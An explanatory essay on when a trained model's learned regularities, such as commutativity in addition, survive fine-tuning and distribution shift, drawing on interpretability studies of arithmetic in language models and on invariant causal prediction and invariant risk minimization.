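# Which learned regularities of a model stay stable under fine-tuning and distribution shift

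## What it means for a trained model to have a stable regularity

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function fitted to examples rather than written by hand as rules. People who study a trained model usually find many regularities in it, which are testable relations between its inputs and outputs. For example, an image classifier may give the same label to a photograph and its mirror image, and a model that does arithmetic may give the same total whichever number comes first. Some regularities still hold when the inputs change or a developer trains the model further, and others break. Anyone who tests a model once and then relies on the result needs to know which kind the test found. "Stable" also has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

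### Weights, training and inputs

A model is usually written as a function f_θ, where θ stands for its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the function (as in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). A small network has thousands of weights and a large one many billions. A loss function L(θ) measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. Training repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights then stay fixed, and the model turns any new input x into an output f_θ(x).

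Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word, or a piece of a word or number) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, starting from the pretrained weights. Instruction tuning, a common form of fine-tuning, uses examples of requests with suitable replies. Fine-tuning changes the weights from θ to θ′, so the result is a different function, even if the developer keeps the same name for the model.

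A distribution describes how often each input occurs. A distribution shift is a change in which inputs occur, or how often, between training and use, while the model stays the same. An environment is one of several conditions under which someone collects data, such as one hospital among many, each with its own distribution. In an intervention, someone sets a variable in the world, the input, or the network to a chosen value and observes what follows.

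A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. A representation is the pattern of activations that encodes an input. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan found that when the language model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct adds numbers, its middle layers contain signals for the digit sums and the carries, well before the layers that determine the next token of the answer. A mechanism is the internal computation that turns such representations into the network's behaviour.

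### Three functions that fit the same sums

Suppose a small network is trained to add two numbers from 00 to 99 and return a three-digit total. There are 10,000 possible inputs, and the training set holds 5,000 of them, drawn at random except that it accidentally contains no carry cascades. A cascade occurs when a carry from the units raises a tens total of 9 to 10, which produces another carry. In 47 + 55, for example, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units carry a 1, so the total is 102. Ten pairs of tens digits add up to 9 and 45 pairs of units digits produce a carry, so 450 of the 10,000 inputs are cascades.

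Suppose also that the trained network gets all 5,000 training sums right. It may have learned addition. It may have become a lookup table, which stores the 5,000 answers and returns some default, say 999, for everything else. Or it may follow a digit rule, which computes each digit from its own column and adds a carry only if the two digits in the next column to the right total 10 or more by themselves. For 47 + 55, the digit rule gives 2 in the units and 0 in the tens. It gives 0 in the hundreds because 4 + 5 is less than 10, so its answer is 002 instead of 102. The digit rule's answer is exactly 100 too low on every cascade and correct on every other input.

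The digit rule has a counterpart in real networks. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models), trained on five-digit sums, that handled simple carries but failed on cascading ones. A second model with a different random start, optimisation algorithm and answer format used essentially the same method and had the same weakness. The paper's successor, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), points out that such a model returns 0901 for 555 + 446 instead of 1001, yet still reaches 99% accuracy.

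Quirke and colleagues trained 46 small transformers, mostly of two or three layers, and enriched the training data with the cases that early models had failed. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions, and the researchers' analysis suggested an exact method for carrying across many digits. They could rule out a lookup table because five-digit addition has ten billion possible questions, their models had about ten million weights, and each training step used fresh examples. That argument doesn't work for two-digit addition, because a network with a million weights has ample room to store all 10,000 answers.

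Large pretrained language models seem to do arithmetic with something between an algorithm and a memorised table. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that matter most when four such models complete prompts like "226 – 68 =". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5%, were enough. Most responded to a simple numerical pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180 or an even first number, and slightly raised the scores of answers that fitted it. The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on prompts that fitted it dropped by 29% on average, from 95%, and fell less on other prompts. They called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They cautioned that the models they studied read several digits as one token, and that models that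 read digit by digit might work differently. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes language models' errors on longer sums to a related shortcut, in which the model writes the answer from left to right and looks only one digit ahead for carries.

A perfect score on the training inputs does not determine which function a model has learned, because more than one function can produce that score. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes this point about any model with 100% accuracy on any dataset.

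Three regularities are useful for studying a network f that adds two-digit numbers a and b. Swapping the numbers leaves the answer the same, so f(a, b) = f(b, a). The last digit of the answer depends only on the last digits of a and b. Raising a by 1 raises the answer by 1.

| Function | Correct on the training set | Correct on all 10,000 inputs | Swapping | Last digit | Adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
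| Addition | 100% | 100% | holds | holds | holds |
| Lookup table | 100% | 50% | fails for nearly half of all inputs | fails | fails |
| Digit rule | 100% | 95.5% | holds | holds | fails where a cascade starts or ends |

Each regularity rules out some functions but not others. The digit rule, for example, satisfies swapping and the last-digit relation on every input, but it is not addition. Raising a by 1 should raise the sum by 1, yet the rule gives 099 for 44 + 55 and 000 for 45 + 55.

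### When the inputs change, and when the weights change

Suppose the two-digit network is deployed and receives all 10,000 sums equally often. If it follows the digit rule, it now gets 4.5% of them wrong. The network has not changed, and it would already have returned 002 for 47 + 55 on the day training ended. The description "this network adds" failed because it was true of the inputs people had checked but false of the function as a whole. When only the input distribution shifts, no other kind of failure is possible. A regularity that holds for every input cannot break, and one that holds for most inputs can only hold more or less often as the mix of inputs changes.

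The violation rate is the total probability of the inputs on which the regularity fails, so if a shift makes no input more than k times as frequent as before, the rate grows at most k-fold. A regularity that fails on 0.1% of inputs before a shift with k = 5 fails on at most 0.5% afterwards. This gives no useful limit when the shift introduces inputs that had probability zero, because k is then infinite. The cascades never appeared in training, so a violation rate of zero on the training distribution gave no assurance about them.

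A model's accuracy at addition can fall mildly or severely when the inputs change. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), every frontier model tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, added less accurately as the numbers got longer, though the decline was not always steady. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the ten digits with ten arbitrary symbols and gave models the same sums. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, fell from 99.81% to 7.51%. Since the rule of addition doesn't depend on notation and the weights were identical in both tests, whatever the model computed must have depended on the familiar digits.

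Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the function itself. A regularity that held for every possible input may be gone afterwards, and testing f_θ does not directly show what f_θ′ will do. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on sums in the symbol notation. Its score on symbol sums rose from 0.58% to 30.66%, but its score on ordinary sums fell from 83% to zero. When they used the same kind of data with a method that learns from pairs of correct and incorrect answers, the model still scored 50.73% on ordinary sums. How much of a regularity survives therefore depends on the training method as well as the data. The score of zero is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost the ability to add ordinary numbers, or it may still compute the total but write it in symbols.

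### A relation in the data and a relation in the model

Suppose the training sums come from a shop's ledger whose clerk always writes the larger number first. If the first number is below 50, the second is too, so the total is always below 100. This rule fails in another shop, where the clerk writes the smaller number first and the ledger includes 35 + 80 = 115. Such a relation is spurious, meaning that it helps prediction in the training data but changes with the environment. The relation "the total is a + b" is invariant, meaning that it holds in both shops. A family of statistical methods for finding causes also relies on comparing environments in this way.

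These facts describe how labels depend on features in the ledgers. We can't tell from the first ledger whether a model trained on it relies on the size of the first number, because that is a fact about how the model's outputs depend on its inputs. We can test this by holding b at 80, changing a from 85 to 35, and checking whether the hundreds digit disappears from the model's output. The first ledger doesn't include 35 + 80, so the test has to use an input outside the training data.

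The same distinction arises in research on explaining individual predictions. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, can also divide a prediction among the input features, but this requires a way to treat a feature as unknown. For example, a model might compute 2a and ignore b, in a dataset where b always equals a. If the analyst fills in b with arbitrary values, the output doesn't change, so b gets no credit. If the analyst fills in only values consistent with what is known of the other feature, b gets credit because knowing b reveals a. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither treatment is right in general and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or the data. According to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), arbitrary values produce combinations that never arise in practice,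 while realistic values require an estimate of the data distribution, which introduces errors. Someone who cannot query the model at all can only get the explanation that is true to the data.

A relation in the data can change while the model's version of it stays stable, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose the second shop's till shows only two digits, so the ledger records 102 as 02. A frozen model that adds correctly keeps all its regularities but now disagrees with the ledger on 4,950 of the 10,000 possible sums. This change in environment alters the labels, so it is not a distribution shift in the narrow sense. The fine-tuned Qwen model is the opposite case, since the arithmetic in the data stayed fixed but the model lost the relation. So evidence that a relation in the world is invariant, however good, does not show that a model has learned it, nor is a relation's stability in a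 model evidence that it is true.

### The parts of a stability claim

A stability claim states that a named regularity holds, to a stated tolerance, under a stated class of changes, at a stated level. The level is the output, the representation or the mechanism. At the output level the claim has a compact form. Let v(f, x) be 1 if the function f breaks the regularity at input x, and 0 if it does not. Every change c in the class C yields a function f_c and a distribution of inputs P_c. The claim with tolerance ε is then:

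for every c in C, the probability that v(f_c, x) = 1, with x drawn from P_c, is at most ε.

Under an input shift, f_c is the old function and only P_c changes. Under fine-tuning, f_c is the new function f_θ′. Because the claim covers every change in C, a single change that pushes the violation rate above ε refutes it, however well the regularity holds on average. The claim therefore has to state C explicitly. For example, "swapping is stable" becomes testable when it is written as "swapping fails on at most one input in a thousand, for any mixture of two-digit sums, and after fine-tuning for up to 1,000 steps on three-digit sums".

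The two halves of that example differ in how completely they can be checked. The two-digit network has only 10,000 inputs, so a computer can try them all. If swapping holds on every input, it holds with zero tolerance under any distribution over them, and no further test is needed while the weights stay the same. The fine-tuning half concerns functions that do not exist yet, one for each possible combination of dataset, order of examples and training settings. Experiments can test only a sample of these.

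The tolerance used in a test can decide its result. Yan and colleagues tested swapping on 50,000 pairs of numbers, using ten answers per question, generated with some randomness. They counted a violation when the model got one order right and the other wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B this happened in 3,961 pairs (about 8%) if five of the ten answers were enough to count, and in 151 pairs (0.3%) if all ten had to agree. This definition of a violation also mixes the regularity with correctness. A model that gives the same wrong total in both orders rightly passes, but so does one that gives two different wrong totals. On sums in symbol notation the strict count fell to 29 pairs, but this is weak evidence of a better grasp of swapping, because the model got only 0.58% of those sums right, which left few pairs that could count as violations.

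The level matters because a regularity can hold at one of the three levels and fail at another. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) gave pretrained language models subtraction problems with negative answers. Qwen3-8B got 4.44% of them right. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's activations as its input, to predict whether the answer should be negative. For this model, the probe was right 100% of the time. The relation "the sign of a − b is negative when a is smaller than b" held in the representation but failed in the output. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations, for example with interchange interventions, which put activations from one input into the processing of another.

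A claim that a mechanism is stable must also specify how finely the mechanism is described. Quirke and colleagues found the same sub-tasks in the same order in every accurate model, whether it was trained on addition alone or on addition and subtraction together. Each model sums the digits in each column, classifies the column as certain to carry, certain not to carry, or dependent on its neighbour, and then resolves the uncertain cases. Which component did which sub-task varied from model to model, as did the number of spare copies. The claim that retraining preserves the mechanism was therefore true of these models if "mechanism" means the algorithm, but false if it means the specific components that carry it out.

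### Accuracy and insensitivity to noise

Unlike measuring accuracy, testing whether a model gives the same answer to a + b and b + a requires no answer key. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023), a language model generates its own training examples for longer sums, and requiring its answers in both orders to match lowers the error rate of the generated data. This check catches only errors that differ between the two orders, so the digit rule would pass it on every cascade.

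A model can also fit its training data without learning the underlying regularity. In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (2024), models learned from expressions in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after a fixed limit. With 3,000 examples, a model fitted its whole training set but did not reach high accuracy on new tests of commutativity, the rule that swapping two terms leaves the result unchanged. With enough examples, though still far fewer than all possible combinations, the models passed 99%. They did no better with the plus sign than with a second operator, ⊕, and the researchers concluded that the models had learned the rule without relying on numerical calculation.

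A regularity can stay stable while accuracy falls, and can even explain the fall. Many of the errors in *AI-rithmetic* occur at close carries, columns whose digits total 9 or 10, where the model carries on a 9 or fails to carry on a 10. The errors largely fit the assumption that each close carry goes wrong independently with the same probability p, so a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)^n. With p fixed at 1%, accuracy would fall as sums get longer, from about 90% with ten close carries to about 61% with fifty.

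Insensitivity to small input noise is a different property, which requires that a slight change to the input leave the output nearly the same. This is usually desirable for a photograph with a little grain, but for addition it depends on the change. An extra space in "47 + 55" should not affect the output, while changing 55 to 56 should increase it by exactly 1. A function that returns 100 for every input is perfectly insensitive to noise, and its output also stays the same when the two numbers are swapped. A stability claim concerns a particular relation, which may require the output to change in a specific way.

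### A regularity that ought to break

If we fine-tune the two-digit addition network on subtraction, with the same pair of numbers as input and a − b as the target, and the training succeeds, then f(a, b) = f(b, a) fails for all 9,900 inputs where a and b differ. This is correct, because a network that kept the regularity would return the same answer for 47 − 55 and 55 − 47, and at least one of the two would be wrong. The network should instead satisfy f(a, b) = −f(b, a).

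The definition handles this case only because it separates whether a regularity held from whether it should have held. The first question is settled by measurement, and here swapping the operands no longer left the answer the same. The second depends on the task. A claim that the regularity should have held would be wrong here, because its class of changes included training on an operation for which the regularity is false. Making the operator part of the input repairs the claim. After fine-tuning on subtraction, a network should have learned that swapping the operands reverses the sign of a difference, and it should still give the same answer to a sum when they are swapped. A network that loses the regularity for sums has been damaged.

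The last-digit relation needs a similar correction, which is easier to miss. In 57 − 45 = 12 and 47 − 55 = −8, the last digits of a and b are 7 and 5, but the answers end in 2 and 8. When negative numbers are written with a minus sign in front, the last digit of a − b depends on the sign of the answer as well as on the last digits of a and b. A test that used the old relation unchanged would report a fault in a network that subtracts perfectly.

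Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an accurate addition model into a larger network and trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most of the resulting networks quickly became accurate at both. In one that they examined closely, 48 of the working components came from the addition model. After training, 42 of these were used for addition, 40 for subtraction with a positive answer and 29 for subtraction with a negative answer, so many had two or three uses. Components that had computed column sums typically now computed column differences as well. The network could still add, but the mechanism inherited from the addition model had not stayed intact. When the researchers instead restored the copied weights every 100 steps to preserve that mechanism, accuracy was lower.

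The wrong symmetry also occurs in practice. A model that drops the minus sign returns 8 for both 47 − 55 and 55 − 47, so it satisfies f(a, b) = f(b, a) where it should not. Jobanputra and colleagues found this error in pretrained models. OLMo-2-32B got 13.65% of the problems with negative answers right, and 96.55% when the scoring ignored the sign. Qwen3-8B rose only from 4.44% to 36.89%, so a missing sign accounts for a minority of its errors. The models failed in the same way on problems in the form −b + a, which suggests a general difficulty with writing negative answers rather than a symmetry left over from addition. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports that sign errors inside otherwise correct calculations persist in current frontier systems. In the eight model pairs that Jobanputra and colleagues compared, though, the instruction-tuned versions scored between 88%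 and 100% on problems with negative answers, against at most 64% for the pretrained ones. They could inspect the tuning data only for OLMo-2, where they found subtraction problems with negative answers, and they suspect that such examples caused the improvement.

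## Using invariance across environments to find causes

Economists were looking for relations that hold across conditions, as the ledger example did with two shops, long before machine learning. In the 1940s Trygve Haavelmo described economies with systems of equations, and called an equation autonomous if it stays the same when an intervention replaces one of the others. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward similarly argued that a relation causally explains an outcome only if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on its variables. According to *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018), Haavelmo already knew that causes produce invariant relations, but inferring causes from invariance is recent. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this inference into a statistical procedure, now known as invariant causal prediction,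 in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*.

### Testing every subset of variables

Let Y be the quantity to explain, and let X1, X2 and so on up to Xp be the variables that might cause it. An analyst has recorded all of them in several environments. Peters and colleagues assume that some subset S₀ of the variables produces Y in the same way in every environment:

Y = g(X_S₀, noise)

X_S₀ stands for the variables in S₀, and the noise stands for everything else that affects Y. The function g and the distribution of the noise are the same in all environments, and the noise is independent of the causes. The distribution of the X variables can change in any way. So Y has the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same values of the causes.

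For every subset S of the predictors, including the empty one, the procedure tests whether the distribution of Y given X_S is the same in all environments. The test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, the significance level, which might be 5%. The procedure then outputs the variables that appear in every subset that passes. For linear relations, a simple version of the test fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals (the errors left over) have the same mean and variance in each environment.

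Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the output contains only true causes. The test accepts the true set S₀ with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, S₀ is one of the sets in the intersection, so the intersection cannot contain anything outside S₀. The proof relies only on the test of S₀, so the analyst does not have to correct for running the others. Wrongly accepting another set can only shrink the output. The guarantee does not cover causes the method misses, and an empty output always satisfies it.

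### Three environments worked by hand

Suppose X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. Y equals X1 plus noise with variance 1, and X2 equals Y plus noise of its own. All the variables are normally distributed with mean zero. In environment A, X1 has variance 1 and the noise in X2 has variance 1. Environment B differs from A only in that X1 has variance 4, and environment C differs from A only in that the noise in X2 has variance 4. The table gives the best regression weights for each subset and the variance of the remaining error.

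| Variables used | A | B | C | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 5 | error 2 | fails | passes |
| X1 | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 | passes | passes |
| X2 | weight 0.67, error 0.67 | weight 0.83, error 0.83 | weight 0.33, error 1.33 | fails | fails |
| X1 and X2 | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | weights 0.8 and 0.2, error 0.8 | passes | fails |

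With data from A and B, {X1} and {X1, X2} both pass. X2 is an effect of Y, but Y produces X2 the same way in A and B, so X2 is equally useful for predicting Y in both. The intersection is {X1}, which is correct.

With data from A and C, the larger noise in X2 changes the best weights, so {X1, X2} fails. But Y has variance 2 in both environments, so the empty set passes. The procedure keeps only variables that appear in every passing set, so it identifies none. With all three environments, only {X1} passes.

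Choosing the wrong set can make predictions worse in a new environment. A model fitted to A and B with both variables predicts Y as 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2, with an error variance of 0.5. In C, its error variance rises to 1.25, while that of a prediction from X1 alone stays at 1. Bühlmann states more generally that, for linear models, the causal coefficients minimise the worst squared error over all environments that leave Y's mechanism unchanged.

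In milder environments, though, the causal model leaves out useful information. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang et al., 2025) gives the example of telling cows from camels, where 95% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant model ignores the background because its link with the animal varies between environments, so wherever more than half of the cows stand on grass, it is likely to predict less well than a model that uses the background.

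*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) gives the general condition for a set to pass. If the environments are varied enough, a set passes exactly when it contains every direct cause of Y and none of Y's descendants, the variables that Y influences directly or through others. This requires two kinds of variation. Changes that reach the causes of Y, as in B, rule out sets that omit a cause, and changes downstream of Y, as in C, rule out sets that contain a descendant. A set containing X1 and an irrelevant variable X3 could still pass, so the causes are the smallest passing set but not the only one. In Patel's simulations with eight variables, sets that added a harmless variable to the true causes passed 92% to 100% of the time.

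### The premises of the argument

The inference from invariance to causes rests on four premises:

- The mechanism that produces Y from its causes is the same in every environment.
- No environment acts on Y except through the listed variables.
- The environments differ enough that every set missing a cause fails.
- The list includes all the causes of Y, and no unlisted variable affects both Y and its causes.

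If all four premises hold, the variables common to every passing set are the causes of Y. If only the premise about differences between environments fails, the method misses causes but keeps its guarantee against false ones, which depends on the other three premises.

### When an environment changes Y itself

Mechanisms often vary between environments. *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* (Mey and Castro, 2024) gives the example of a disease studied in several countries, where the same risk factors do more harm if health care is poor. Its method gives each environment its own linear coefficients and requires only that the noise in Y have the same distribution everywhere. If the weight of X1 were 2 in a fourth environment, {X1} would fail the original test but pass this one, because the error variance would still be 1. Mey and Castro prove that, with unlimited data and under mild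 conditions, any set missing a cause fails for almost all values of the coefficients, so differences between mechanisms provide evidence about causes. They say the unchanged noise is arguably their strongest assumption. It could plausibly fail in the disease example, since poor health care might make outcomes more erratic as well as worse.

An environment can also act on Y directly. Suppose a fourth environment resembles A but adds 3 to every value of Y before Y influences X2. The regression intercept then shifts by 3 for the empty set and for {X1}, by 1 for {X2}, and by 1.5 for {X1, X2}, so all four sets fail. Peters and colleagues return an empty set in this case, so the violation leads to no causal claim rather than a false one. Bühlmann says the same happens in general with enough data, assuming faithfulness, which rules out influences that cancel exactly. Li and Goeman (2026), in *On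 the error control of invariant causal prediction*, instead return all the variables, because no passing set excludes any of them. An analyst therefore has to check whether any set passed before interpreting the output.

An analyst can break the same premise by sorting cases into high and low values of Y, or by some effect of Y, because the environment then depends on Y. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, used continents as environments to study fertility rates. Their analysis identified child mortality as a key cause, which agrees with earlier work. It assumes that a country's continent affects fertility only through the nine variables they measured, such as schooling and income, and they call their choices debatable.

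### How different the environments have to be

With a single environment, the method identifies no causes. Adding environments can enlarge the set of identifiable causes but never shrink it. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear systems with normally distributed noise, the method finds every cause of Y if the environments include a separate intervention on each variable other than Y. A single intervention is enough if it acts on the cause furthest downstream and all the other causes directly influence that one.

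The method can miss causes whose influences cancel, even when the interventions are well chosen. Suppose Y = U + V + noise and V = −U + W, where W is V's own noise and has the same distribution as U. Setting U to zero in one environment leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, and so does setting V to zero in another. The empty set therefore passes the invariance test, and the method finds neither cause. Exact cancellation requires finely tuned coefficients, but Patel describes a more ordinary failure. If the response of Y flattens at high values, a large shift in one cause can push Y onto the flat part, where shifts in the other causes no longer matter. In simulations where the shifts failed to expose the causes, the overlap between the output and the true causes fell from 0.41 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The output was usually nearly empty rather than wrong.

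Larger differences between environments reveal more about the causes, but they leave fewer cases with similar X values to compare. Patel tested several ways of checking invariance under strong shifts, with a nominal error rate of 5%. On linear data, two natural designs wrongly rejected the true set in 49% and 100% of runs, while the best compromise did so in 6% to 9% of runs across three types of data. These rejections matter because the guarantee holds only when the true set passes. In one of Patel's simulations, with 1,000 variables and 1,000 samples per run, the intersection contained an average of 0.38 false causes, but with 2,000 samples it contained none.

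### Hidden common causes and nonlinear relations

An unrecorded variable H that influences both X1 and Y makes the noise in Y depend on X1, which violates the model's assumptions. Bühlmann reports that, under faithfulness, the output still contains only ancestors of Y (variables that influence Y directly or through other variables) with probability at least 1 − α. The method may, however, report an indirect cause as a direct one.

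Other approaches try to handle the hidden variables H explicitly. Peters and colleagues weaken the hypothesis by letting the errors depend on the X variables, while still requiring the errors to have the same distribution in every environment. The guarantee still holds if the environments don't directly influence H or Y. But ordinary regression can no longer find the coefficients, and the time needed to search a grid of possible values grows exponentially with the number of variables. BACKSHIFT, a method described in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), assumes that environments only add shifts to a linear system. The hidden variables then contribute the same amount to the covariances in every environment, so their contribution cancels when the analyst subtracts one environment's covariances from another's. If the shifts vary enough, the remaining differences can identify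 the coefficients.

Bühlmann's anchor regression is designed for robust prediction rather than identifying causes. It adds to ordinary regression a penalty on errors that vary with the environment. A stronger penalty protects against larger shifts of the kind seen in the data, even if the environments affect Y directly. Bühlmann calls the result a "diluted form of causality".

The linear version of the test can also fail when relations are nonlinear. A straight line fitted to a curve depends on where the data lie, so the best line can change between environments even if the curve does not. The true set of causes can then fail the test, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues point out that the guarantee may be lost. They replace the regression test with a general test of whether Y is independent of the environment given X_S. No known test of this kind controls its error rate for every possible distribution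 and still has useful power, so they compared several in simulations. They found it hard to detect the causes when there were more than two.

### Too many subsets

There are 2^p subsets of p variables, so 20 variables give more than a million and 40 give more than a trillion. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the sets or first discarding variables with no predictive value. In a study of 6,170 yeast genes, they preselected ten candidate causes for each gene and tested sets of at most three.

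Gu and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can find invariant predictors in general unless P = NP. Even with only two environments and linear relations, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both, including when the data determine the true set. They note that fast approximations, by contrast, work well for finding a few good predictors under mild conditions. Their own estimator penalises each variable according to how much using it makes predictions vary between environments. Raising the penalty gradually moves the solution from the most predictive model to the causal one, but the fast version of the estimator reaches the causal model only if the variables have a simple enough structure.

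Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data*, reformulate the search so that standard optimisation software can discard whole groups of subsets at once. They require the regression coefficients and the prediction error to be the same in every environment, which catches changes in coefficients that a test on residuals alone can miss. To decide whether a variable is a cause, they find the most invariant set that leaves it out. If even that set is not invariant enough, they conclude that the variable is a cause. The software also reports how far a solution could be from the best one. The search can still take exponential time in the worst case, consistent with the hardness result. In experiments on simulated data and a controlled physical system, the method found more causes than its competitors at the same error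 rate.

### A cautious method that often returns little

The guarantee against any false cause makes the method conservative. In 100 simulated settings, Peters and colleagues found that it kept the rate of false selections below 5%, while the rates of six competing methods reached 40% or more. It was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 settings, and a competitor that exploits non-normal noise was best in 54. Bühlmann reports that in the yeast data the method found only eight causal links, and experiments that deleted single genes confirmed six as strong effects. The other two may be weak effects or errors. Errors would be unsurprising, since hidden influences and nonlinear relations are likely among thousands of genes.

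Several researchers have tried to extract more information from the same tests. Heinze-Deml and colleagues consider a case where the causes must be either {X1, X3} or {X2, X3}. The intersection is {X3}, but the analyst also learns that at least one of X1 and X2 is a cause. Li and Goeman extend this idea. In a simulation with ten variables, eight of them causes, the original method returned only one variable at 80% confidence. At the same confidence, their version also correctly showed that a particular set of four variables contained at least three causes.

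The other option allows some false causes but limits their expected share of the output to 20%. In the same simulation, it produced a set of seven variables, two of which (29%) were not causes. This is compatible with the limit, which applies on average rather than to each data set.

### When the target is a trained model's output

The same reasoning can apply when Y is the output of a trained model and the X variables describe its input, though this is an inference from the premises rather than an experimental result. Peters and colleagues let an experimenter create environments by randomising the X variables, which is easy with a model because a tester can usually send it any input.

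Most of the premises then become easier to satisfy. While the weights stay fixed, the mechanism from input to output is the same in every environment, and the tester can avoid intervening on the output. Drawing inputs at random rules out hidden common causes, because nothing can influence both a random input and the model's response to it. Logs of ordinary use can still have hidden common causes, since an unlisted part of the prompt may affect the output and also be correlated with a listed variable. Fine-tuning changes the mechanism, so the model before and after fine-tuning cannot serve as two environments for this method.

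In the two-digit addition network, the method can distinguish correct addition from the digit rule, even though the two give identical answers on the training set. Let Y be the hundreds digit of the network's answer, T the total of the two tens digits, and K whether the units digits produce a carry. One environment samples uniformly from the 9,550 inputs without a carry cascade, and the other from all 10,000 inputs. Suppose the network adds correctly. When T is 9, Y is always 0 in the first environment but is 1 in 45% of cases in the second, so {T} fails. The empty set fails because Y is 1 in 47.1% of cases in the first environment and 49.5% in the second. {K} fails because, among inputs with a carry, Y is 1 in 50% of cases in the first and 55% in the second. Only {T, K} passes, so the method identifies both variables as causes. If the network follows the digit rule instead, both {T} and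 {T, K} pass, and their intersection is {T}, so the method identifies only T as a cause.

A tester who can set the inputs can get the same answer here without testing every subset, by holding T at 9 and switching K from no carry to a carry. The full procedure is more useful when the tester has only records from several sources, but then hidden common causes become a concern again.

The harder problem is choosing the variables. Nearly all of a model's input pixels or tokens may affect its output at least slightly, so a complete list of causes at that level would explain very little. A useful answer needs variables such as T and K, each of which groups many inputs, and the method cannot supply them. Suppose the tester of the correct adder had listed only whether a is at least 50 and whether b is at least 50. All four subsets would fail. For example, when a is at least 50 and b is below 50,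 the total reaches 100 in 44% of cases in one environment and 49% in the other. The method would identify no cause, although the output depends on both numbers, because the two variables omit details the network uses.

For images, even defining the variables is difficult. The example of cows and camels treats body shape and background colour as separate features, but a classifier receives only pixels. Someone has to specify which pixels count as background, and replacing grass with sand also changes the colours and edges around the animal. If the classifier's answer changes, the tester still has to find out which change was responsible. Invariant risk minimization is a method for training networks that is meant to learn suitable features from the data instead.

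## Training networks to rely on invariant relations

Developers usually train a classifier by pooling all their examples, shuffling them and adjusting the weights to lower the average loss, a procedure called empirical risk minimization. The network can lower this loss by using any feature that helps prediction, even if the feature's relation to the label holds only in the training data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most pictures of a tench (a fish) in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also show the fisherman holding it. They also cite networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the X-ray scans.

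Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, attribute part of the problem to shuffling together data from different environments. Suppose 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand in green pastures, and 90% in pictures from another. If the two collections are equally large, 85% of the cows in the pooled data stand on green, which makes the background a good predictor. Shuffling removes the difference between the countries, which is the evidence that this relation varies. Training for the worst environment instead of the average does not solve the problem. They prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the largest loss among the training environments amounts to minimising some weighted average of the losses. Any feature that helps in all the training environments still lowers that average.

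### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimization keeps the environments separate and treats the network as two parts. The first part, Φ, turns an input into a representation, and the second part, the classifier w, turns the representation into a prediction. R_e stands for the average loss on data from environment e. The method looks for the Φ and w with the lowest total loss over the training environments, subject to one condition:

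for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss R_e than w.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1 equally often, and an object's colour agrees with it in 90% of cases in one environment and 80% in another. Among objects with the colour that goes with +1, the average label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the first environment and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the second. No single classifier based on colour is therefore optimal in both environments, so the condition excludes a representation that encodes only colour. If the object's shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases everywhere, the average label among objects with the shape that goes with +1 is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in both environments, and a representation that encodes only shape satisfies the condition.

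For the usual loss functions, the condition holds exactly when cases with the same representation have the same average label in every environment. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) points out that with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, and no restriction on w, the condition reduces to a conditional independence statement. Invariant causal prediction tests the same kind of statement for subsets of recorded variables. Here, training constructs the variables from pixels or words, so nobody has to list them beforehand. For numerical targets, the condition is also looser than a test for equal residuals because it concerns only averages. Such a test would fail if the noise in Y were larger in one environment than in another, but the condition could still hold.

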